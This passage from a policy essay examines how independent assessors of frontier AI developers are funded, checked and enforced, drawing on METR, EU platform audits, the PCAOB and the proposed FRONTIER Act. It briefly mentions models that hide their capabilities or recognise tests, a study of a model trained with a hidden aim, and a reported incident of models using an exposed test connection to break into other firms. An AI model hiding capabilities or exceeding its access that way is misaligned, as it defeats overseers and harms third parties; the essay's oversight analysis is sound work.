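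The playbook doesn't address who may approve or block that report. The forum's minimum is also poorly suited to finding problems that the developer hasn't noticed. Larkfield might honestly believe that an assessor of its public chatbot doesn't need to know about the unfiltered internal version. If the developer decides what is necessary, the assessor can investigate only the risks that the developer has already thought of.

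### Dependence without a fee

According to METR's account of its funding, it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at the frontier ones. This deals with most of the problem of fees. The remaining problem is that METR uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

Access is the main thing an assessor could lose. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot. It let companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and readers lose little from that. But METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and readers would want those comparisons when deciding which developer to trust.

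Shares create a more direct conflict. Suppose a biologist leaves Larkfield for an assessment firm and keeps $2 million of Larkfield stock. If a harsh report would cut the share price by 5%, writing it would cost the biologist $100,000. An assessor with shares in a rival would be tempted to be too harsh. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, so some people would have to stay off certain assessments instead.

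The prospect of a job can influence an assessor who owns no shares. Someone who hopes to work at Larkfield has a reason to be agreeable, and someone who has just left may be reluctant to criticize friends or, just as easily, too harsh because of a grudge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that experts who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field are still scarce, so the same people tend to work for developers, assess them and write the proposed standards. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing, for example, has coauthors from both METR and Apollo.

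*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

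METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that its staff aren't too friendly with the company to criticize it. But an assessor can be honest for years and still have its access revoked the first time its honesty seriously harms the developer.

### Giving assessors rights

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and assessors. Experts are so scarce that barring former developer employees from all assessment for a year could do more harm than good, because it would sideline some of the best testers. A narrower rule would let a former Larkfield employee assess other developers immediately but bar them from assessing Larkfield for a year or two. California's 12-month limit for registered auditors is similar but narrower still. Assessors who join developers need a rule too, and the waiting period Congress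 imposed on financial auditors after Enron is a reasonable model.

Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to disclose their financial relationships. A public register of interests could list each assessor's shares, recent employers and free computing credits from developers. Personal relationships are more delicate, so an assessor could report them privately to the licensing office, which would decide whether someone should stand aside. A register would let critics check for conflicts of interest without relying on an assessor to be as candid as METR, though it wouldn't remove the conflicts.

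Standard contract terms would stop a developer from offering its business only to assessors who accept a veto over publication. It would probably be fairest to give the developer a short, fixed time to correct factual errors and request redactions. The assessor could then publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, noting what it had removed and why. If they disagreed about a redaction, an official with security clearance could decide.

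The most important remedy is a legal right of access, because developers could then no longer threaten to shut the assessor out. The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission this right. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A private assessor working under contract has no such power. Lawmakers could extend it to licensed assessors, make it cover records and staff as well as models, and protect employees who speak to assessors.

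An assessor can only demand things it knows about, so the law should also require a senior executive to sign a complete list of the models in use inside the company, including versions without safeguards. There should be a penalty for knowingly leaving a model out.

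## Checking whether a pass can be trusted

An assessor with full access and no financial reason to be lenient can still miss problems. Most people who rely on its reports see only the verdict, so they need to know how far they can trust a pass from that assessor.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the answer:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) / P(pass)

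The left side is the probability that a developer is sound, given that it passed. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of developers are sound, and that the assessor wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones and catches 70% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 760 of the 800 sound ones pass, and so do 60 of the 200 unsound ones. Of the 820 that pass, 760 are sound, so a pass raises a reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 80% to about 93%.

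If the assessor catches only 10% of unsound developers, 180 of them pass, and 760 of the 940 passes are deserved, or about 81%. The reader was already 80% confident before the assessment, so the certificate adds almost nothing. To raise confidence to 99%, the assessor would have to catch about 96% of unsound developers.

Outsiders therefore need to know the catch rate most of all, but hardly any of them know it. They hear about developers that failed unfairly, because those developers complain, but a developer that should have failed but passed has no reason to mention it.

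The pass rate is easy to find, but it's not enough alone to tell whether the assessor is lax or most developers are sound. In the example, the weak assessor passes 94% of developers. The better assessor would also pass 94% if more than 98% of developers were sound.

An assessor's catch rate can also differ by type of problem. The same assessor might notice 90% of missing documents but only 10% of models that hide what they can do, so a single average could be very misleading.

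### Estimating the catch rate

Most of the usual methods were designed for industries with hundreds of companies. Some of them still work with a handful.

| Method | What it needs | Possible for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks on random samples | A second team with the same access | Yes, by sampling individual checks within each company |
| Planted faults | Secret help from someone inside the company | Yes, and probably the most informative |
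| Two assessors on the same case | Two qualified teams that use different methods | Yes, though experts are scarce |
| Results bunched just inside a limit | Hundreds of readings against a numerical limit | Hardly ever |
| Later incidents at companies that passed | Honest incident reports, and time | For small incidents, not for catastrophes |

Back-checks exposed the false passes in Gujarat, where the study covered 473 plants. Sampling from six AI companies would reveal little, but a single assessment can contain hundreds of separate checks, such as whether a filter blocks a certain request or whether a former employee can still copy a model's weights. A second team could repeat a random fifth of them. If it found ten real faults, seven of which the first assessor had reported, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 70%, but with only ten faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere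 from 35% to 93%. The range would narrow as back-checks accumulated over several years.

Back-checks count only the faults that the second team can find. Planted faults avoid this problem because somebody has the full list. The licensing office could arrange for Larkfield's head of security to leave a former employee's account active, alter a test log, or add a model with a hidden flaw to the versions the assessor will examine. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access, did not. This suggests that planted faults could also measure how much restricting access reduces an assessor's ability to find faults.

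Testing certifiers with planted faults has some practical difficulties. A planted fault may be easier to find than a real one, and somebody at the developer has to keep it secret. Nobody should weaken the security of a model that thieves would want, so it would be safer to plant faults in copies of systems with nothing valuable on them.

Two assessors who examine the same company separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first assessor found six of the second's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of faults and that its 12 come from a total of about 20. The two lists cover 16 of them, leaving about four that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. But the method assumes that the assessors work independently. If both rely on the same standard tests, they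 will miss the same faults, and the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

Bunching just below the limit was a striking sign of false readings in Gujarat, but frontier developers produce far too few comparable numbers to show such a pattern. Bunching can also be innocent, since a company that has to stay under a limit may aim to finish just below it.

Later incidents can discredit an assessor's work, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal discredited PwC's reports on Facebook. Catastrophes are too rare to show what share of problems an assessor catches, but smaller events, such as a stolen password or a user getting around a filter, happen often enough to compare with what the assessor wrote beforehand. A break-in still doesn't prove the assessor was careless, because good safeguards sometimes fail.

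### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The closest test so far on very rich technology companies is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Google, Meta and X run services subject to this rule. The audits cover these services but not how the companies train AI models, though the act is moving closer to frontier AI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the list of services subject to Article 37, and Slaughter and May (2026) report that it has to comply by January 2027.

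The platforms published the first round of DSA audits in late 2024. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press noted that many of the big firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

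The auditors look stricter in their overall opinions than in their opinions on individual obligations. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative reports, including qualified ones, for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round. In the second, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Each platform has dozens of obligations, and failing one is usually enough for a negative overall opinion. On individual obligations, only 11% of opinions were negative in the first round and 6% in the second.

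The failures were also mostly on duties that are easy to check. The most common failure was on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how to appeal. On this duty, 43% of the second-round reports were negative. The DSA's most important duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Albert found that X was the only platform whose auditor gave a negative opinion on these duties in the first round.

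KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the falling share of negative opinions as steady improvement. It may be right, but a pass rate can't show whether compliance improved. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second, although according to Albert it kept the same auditor. Either Wikipedia became much worse at following the law within a year, or the auditor checked more thoroughly.

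### What the platform auditors declined to judge

In the first round, the auditors of four platforms gave no opinion on some of the most important duties because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY left out for Facebook and six that KPMG left out for TikTok. EY said it did this because the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Albert suspects the auditors were worried about liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

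Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps were in the areas where a regulator had found grounds for suspicion and a second opinion would have been most useful.

The auditors were just as cautious about the algorithms that choose what people see on the platforms. Holznagel points out that EY's YouTube report offers no assurance about how these systems are built, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. An AI law that let assessors exclude the model's behavior in this way would leave the main risk unaudited.

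EY also agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. The DSA requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" manner. Facebook defined that as 72 hours, and EY used that definition. Facebook had in effect written part of the standard it was audited against, as Larkfield did with its safety framework.

Holznagel also criticizes the lack of testing. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't save the user's choice. An auditor could have noticed this in a few minutes on a phone, but EY didn't mention it as a problem. Holznagel would like auditors to send platforms large numbers of test complaints and see how they are handled, which is similar to planting faults.

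Auditors can also check the same duty differently, which is another reason to doubt a pass. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how the auditors of eight platforms checked the rule that influencers must be able to label paid posts. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested it with different degrees of rigor, but all eight platforms passed.

The audits of X are closer to a comparison of two assessors on the same case. In the first round, FTI judged X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them. FTI found basic gaps, and X never produced a separate assessment of data risks that it claimed to have. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk assessment, citing the investigation as one reason. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating. By KPMG's count, X's second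 report contained no negative opinions on individual duties, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open.

A strict auditor doesn't always lose the client. In the third round, still incomplete on December 1, 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub had again refused to check ages across its whole site.

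### What the Commission found for itself

By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission, which had led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises from the platform and one with a €120 million fine against X for breaking transparency rules.

Larger fines followed. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the DSA so far, for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. Temu had received a €200 million fine a few months earlier (Corder, 2026). The Commission criticized AliExpress, among other things, for not realistically assessing whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products (Cyprus Mail, 2026). An auditor could have compared the number of reviewers with the number of products, but AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on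 these risk duties.

The Commission has since reached preliminary findings, which the companies can still contest, on two other platform owners whose auditors had declined to judge the same duties. In November 2026 it found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how its feed draws people into harmful "rabbit holes" (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On December 3 it reached a similar conclusion about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. The announcement lists its evidence, including public information, Meta's answers to questions and complaints from national regulators, but doesn't mention the independent audits.

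The auditors had openly withheld their opinions in these cases, so it would be unfair to call them false passes, but an auditor that gives no opinion doesn't catch anything either. On these duties at these companies, the public learned about the problems from the Commission, and the audits seem to have contributed very little. They did reveal some useful details, such as Facebook's 72-hour benchmark, and found many smaller violations.

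The Commission could make the rules much better by forbidding auditors to skip duties that are under investigation and by publishing its own interpretation of vague terms. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are a start, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with them. The DSA sets conditions for auditors but creates no body to inspect their work. Solarova and Pecher (2026) observe that little is known about how well the audits check compliance with the rules on algorithms.

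### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

American financial auditors do have an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after the Enron scandal. Most of its staff work on inspections. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine because they look risky, and a few at random. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls unique among American regulators.

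The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. Inspectors report this deficiency when they think the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The client's accounts may still have been correct, so the rate measures how often auditors did too little work, not how often they missed an error. Inspectors also mostly pick risky audits, so the rate doesn't describe the average audit.

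Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| EY alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB reports that the rate across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025. These are high rates for qualified auditors who know that an inspector may look at their work.

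The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let American inspectors in, so researchers could compare firms that faced inspection with firms that didn't. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result is what one would expect if inspection made auditors more careful.

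The falling deficiency rates are weaker evidence. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. A skeptical post on CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% at about 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. After an attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB, its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant.

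A firm can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, and both the board and the SEC can remove some. The law keeps these disputes secret. CLS Blue Sky Blog calls its suspicion of political pressure speculative, and outsiders have no good way to test it. The Big Four's deficiency rate had also risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters. Audits may have got worse during the pandemic, or inspectors may have got tougher. A deficiency rate depends on both the auditors and the inspectors, just as a pass rate depends on both the companies and the assessor.

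The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' industry body, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection results aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center has an interest in playing down bad results, but it gave this warning in a year when the results were good.

### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and make them public. These studies could begin before any legislature acts, but those funded by AI companies would need protection from the companies' influence.

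A copy of the PCAOB wouldn't work well for such a small industry. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, while an AI assessor might complete four assessments a year. Even if each assessment had a 50% chance of being done badly, the assessor would have a 1 in 16 chance of a year without a bad one. The new body should therefore inspect every assessment of a frontier developer and look for mistakes within each one.

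An AI inspectorate should also do more than read files. PCAOB inspectors mainly judge whether an auditor's evidence supports its opinion. In AI, well-documented tests can support a wrong conclusion if they measured the wrong thing or the model recognized them as tests. The inspectorate would need access to the models so that it could repeat a random sample of tests and plant some faults to see whether the tests catch them. This work requires experts, who are scarce and should not help inspect their former employers.

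Protecting such a body from politics would be harder. The PCAOB is funded by a fee on public companies and brokers, but it still lost part of its budget because the SEC controls how much it can spend. Congress could set an AI inspectorate's levy by law for several years. Congress would have less freedom to protect the inspectorate's board members from dismissal, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss PCAOB members at will.

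Openness may be the best protection left. If the inspectorate had to publish its staff's original findings next to the final ones, with technical secrets removed, outsiders could see when somebody had softened a report. It could also publish the number of planted faults that each assessor found. If an assessor found 14 of 20 planted security faults, the assessor's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the chance of catching an unsound developer falls in the same range, a pass would justify between about 88% and 97% confidence that the developer is sound, given the invented numbers from the start of this section.

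## Acting on a bad finding

A reliable assessor makes little difference if the developer can ignore its findings. The FRONTIER Act sets out, step by step, what should happen after a bad finding. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan, and the steps below would apply if Congress passed it as introduced.

### From report to suspension

Suppose the fictional Larkfield has grown past the bill's upper threshold and must keep a licensed IVO. On March 1 the IVO reports that several hundred employees can copy the weights of a model without safety filters. It recommends cutting that number to 20 and requiring two people to approve any copy. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets these deadlines:

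| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The Under Secretary and Larkfield receive the report at the same time |
| By March 15 | Larkfield tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do |
| Within 7 days, so by March 22 | The IVO gives Larkfield a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| By March 31 | Larkfield sends the government a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

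Because both sides get the report together, Larkfield can't bury it, although the bill doesn't stop the company from commenting on drafts.

The public would learn less than the government. Larkfield has to publish the report, but not the IVO's later opinion on its response, and the bill exempts assessment documents held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. Larkfield could also redact details that would help a thief, which is reasonable here because the weakness may still exist when the report comes out. If the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports, thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it.

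The process speeds up if the IVO decides the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. Suppose on March 10 the IVO finds that someone has been copying the weights in pieces, and its tests show the model could help make a biological weapon. The IVO must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model, even inside the company. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if there isn't time.

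A provisional order served on March 14 would lapse by April 28. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. An order can be narrow, for instance by letting 20 named employees keep using the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model.

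The order covers the development, deployment and internal use of a model, but not its storage, and poorly guarded weights are just as easy to steal when nobody is using them. The Secretary could address this by allowing Larkfield to use the model only after it secures the weights. If the thief already has a full copy, though, an order against Larkfield won't get it back.

### No clear duty to fix the flaw

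Now suppose there is no thief. Larkfield replies on March 15 that its researchers need access to the weights, so it will change nothing. The IVO calls this response inadequate. Larkfield forwards that opinion to the government and publishes the report. It has met every deadline, and the bill doesn't clearly punish it for leaving the flaw in place.

The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day if it failed to retain an IVO, refused access, missed a reporting duty or misrepresented something important in its response. The list doesn't include failing to make a recommended fix, so Larkfield would be safer openly refusing a fix than falsely promising one. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might create a duty to fix flaws, but breaking those rules isn't on the list either. Larkfield could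 also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but the framework's paragraph on theft is so vague that it would be hard to break.

The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the fix, which would produce more evidence but wouldn't limit anyone's access to the weights. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it a strength that the Commerce Department would intervene only at that point.

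There is good reason for some restraint, because if every recommendation were binding, a private firm could give orders to a developer without any official agreeing. But the Under Secretary could decide which recommendations become binding. Larkfield, for example, might get 60 days to limit access and lose use of the unfiltered model if it missed the deadline. This would apply the narrow restrictions from the emergency powers while there was still time to argue about the details.

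### How much the fine would hurt

One violation at $1 million a day costs $365 million over a year. A company at the bill's upper threshold has earned $5 billion over 36 months, or about $1.67 billion a year, so the fine would take

$365 million / $1.67 billion ≈ 22%

of its yearly revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the share is

$365 million / $50 billion ≈ 0.7%.

The larger company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A fine that took the same share of its revenue would have to be about $30 million a day.

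Suppose this larger company refuses for 60 days to show its IVO some security logs, because they would reveal a problem that could delay a $500 million launch. The fine would be at most $60 million. The EU's maximum fine for refusing access to a model, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be $1.5 billion for this company. For the company at the threshold, 3% would be $50 million, much less than a year of the American fine. A daily fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to both.

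The $1 million fine is a maximum, and the government might not sue at all. But a developer can have several violations at once, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order the company to comply. A rich developer would probably take a court order more seriously than the fine, since judges can keep raising the penalty for disobeying it. State attorneys general who have signed up can also sue if the federal government doesn't.

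### Other ways to put pressure on a developer

Boeing's experience shows how much more a suspension can cost than a fine. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, starting in March 2019. Boeing estimated in early 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. In 2021 it agreed to a criminal fine of about $244 million, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement that mostly compensated airlines and victims' families.

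The table compares the main sanctions for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, half of it from one model.

| Sanction | Is it in the bill? | Cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | $45 million over 45 days | Too small for the richest companies, and doesn't clearly cover a refusal to fix |
| Suspension | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | About $3.1 billion in sales over 45 days | Customers lose the model too |
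| Loss of public contracts | No, though states keep control of their own purchasing | Depends on how much it sells to government | Government may need the model |
| Loss of insurance | No | Small, unless the law requires insurance | A rich company can cover its own losses |
| Personal liability of executives | Only for willfully breaking an emergency order | Up to 10 years in prison for the person responsible | Hard to prove who knew what |

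Suspension is the only one of these that could quickly cost a very rich company a noticeable share of its revenue. Breaking an emergency order would also carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, which over a year would come to about 7% of this developer's revenue. But suspension would also harm a hospital that had built its software on the model, which is a good reason to restrict only the dangerous uses where possible.

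The prospect of prison would deter executives much more than a corporate fine, because shareholders pay the fine. The bill requires the IVO's lead partner to sign the assessment report, but doesn't require anyone at Larkfield to sign it. Since the Enron scandal, chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI law could similarly make Larkfield's chief executive certify that a fix was complete. This would make it harder to blame an employee later, although it might discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing.

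### Disputes and appeals

Larkfield would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to share the evidence behind the order and show that it was adequate. But the Secretary would also run the hearing or appoint someone to run it, and so could judge their own order.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional questions. Larkfield could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and appeal if it lost. The final order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Larkfield could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

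According to Hashim, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Stanciuc reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk, much as in the FRONTIER Act, but the department would then still have to prepare its case.

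A judge would protect Larkfield from a Secretary with a grudge, which is a realistic worry given the Center for American Progress's account of how the administration used export controls against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act could leave a developer without its model for 45 days before a judge could look at the evidence. But if a model is helping someone prepare an attack, even a few days of legal argument could be too long.

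A better rule would let the Secretary act at once and require a judge to review the order within about two weeks. Federal judges already work under a similar limit, since a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. The judge in an AI case would need an independent technical adviser, because the developer and the government would each bring their own experts.

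### Why officials might not act

An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, points out that the Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral. The Secretary can suspend any frontier developer's model, but the duty to refer covers only the clients of IVOs, roughly five companies by the post's estimate. For other frontier developers, officials would depend mostly on the companies' own incident reports, and the post notes that the bill gives officials no subpoena power to investigate.

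The Secretary would have strong reasons to wait. Rugaber and colleagues report that investment in data centers and computer equipment has sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, and that President Trump praised AI executives for technology he expects to bring "unbelievable growth". A suspension would immediately hurt customers, shareholders and perhaps government agencies that use the model. If it worked, nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented, so the Secretary might get only blame.

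Officials have hesitated before when a company seemed too important to punish. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to weak controls that had let Mexican drug cartels launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Some staff at the US Justice Department wanted to prosecute, but its leaders settled for $1.9 billion, partly because they feared prosecution would destabilize the financial system, according to a 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee.

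A Secretary who lacked expertise would be more likely to hesitate. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary, whose office the bill doesn't fund. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another critical post, expects that office to be unprepared and underpowered. The government's existing team for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and the bill gives it no role. Without trusted experts, a Secretary might hear one small IVO warn of disaster while hundreds of the developer's specialists insisted that the model was safe.

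If the Secretary did nothing, no other federal official could step in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the emergency power is the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's text explicitly includes the President. This would stop several agencies from harassing a company under different laws, but it would also make any federal response depend on one person's judgment. State attorneys general who had signed up would at least receive the referrals, and Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, unlike Anthropic's draft, isn't written to stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

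Congress would hear about an emergency order within three days, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell Congress when the Secretary turns down a referral. The bill could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a week and send Congress a copy. Having to sign a refusal would make it harder for the Secretary to do nothing.

### The assessor's own liability

If Larkfield's IVO had missed the copied weights and a catastrophe followed, the victims might want to sue the IVO. The bill's immunity would require them to prove that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and ignored an obvious risk that made harm very likely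 to outweigh benefit.

An IVO that never opened Larkfield's access logs because it was lazy would therefore be safe. Victims also couldn't demand the IVO's files right away. The IVO would first get a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case, and the court would have to rule on any such request, so victims would need evidence of the IVO's intentions before they could get its files.

The argument for immunity is that nobody would do the work without it. If an assessor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a client and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, its expected damages are $1 million a year, twice its profit. Juries might also blame a careful assessor in hindsight, and the firms most willing to accept the risk might be those with the least to lose.

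But an assessor with $10 million can't pay a $1 billion judgment. Without immunity, it could lose at most the $10 million, plus any insurance. Victims would recover little either way, but the risk of losing the whole firm would give its owners a reason to check the logs. King argues that IVOs with immunity would still have to do rigorous work to keep their licenses. This is convincing only if the licensing office can recognize poor work.

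*LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) calls legal shields that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has found reliable ways to reduce them. The argument is about such shields in general, but it applies well to assessors, whose methods are also unproven.

The bill casts some doubt on the need for total immunity. It gives none to the unlicensed auditors who would check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, yet it relies on enough of them taking the job. Their risk is smaller because they don't have to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but they could still be sued after a catastrophe.

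A limit on damages would be a better compromise. Germany caps what a negligent financial auditor owes a listed client at €16 million, and removes the cap if the auditor was grossly negligent. An AI law could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a few times their yearly fee, and require them to insure against it. Careful firms could then afford to take part, and the risk of damages would still discourage carelessness.

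### When the developer can end the contract

A company that has signed the White House accord (formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports) faces none of these deadlines or penalties. Its auditor reports to a committee of its own board. If the auditor finds that hundreds of employees can copy the weights, the board may well fix the problem. But it may instead end the contract, and an auditor bound by confidentiality couldn't warn anyone. According to Stan, the signatories also promised to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, so a company could also respond to a bad finding by adding it to the roadmap.

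Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. Months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online, and Anthropic's models had used the connection to break into three other firms. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Freedman runs Fathom, and both writers support the FRONTIER Act, but their point holds for any scheme in which the developer decides what to disclose.

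The FRONTIER Act wouldn't stop a developer from dismissing its IVO after a harsh report. The government would already have the report, however, and the developer would have to hire another IVO or pay the daily fine. But the new IVO might be more lenient. A rule for American listed companies would help here. When one of them changes auditors, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any important disagreements with the old auditor, who must say publicly whether the company's account is accurate. The companies that signed the accord could put the same rule in their audit contracts without waiting for Congress.

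## Protecting consumers without shutting out competitors

Strict assessors, back-checks and levies all cost money, and the richest developers can afford them most easily. A scheme that constrains these companies could therefore also protect them by keeping smaller rivals out of the market.

### Where the two goals meet

Consumer protection has two parts here. AI systems shouldn't injure people, defraud them or cause them other losses, whether or not those people chose to use the system. And a safety seal shouldn't give people more confidence than the assessor's work supports.

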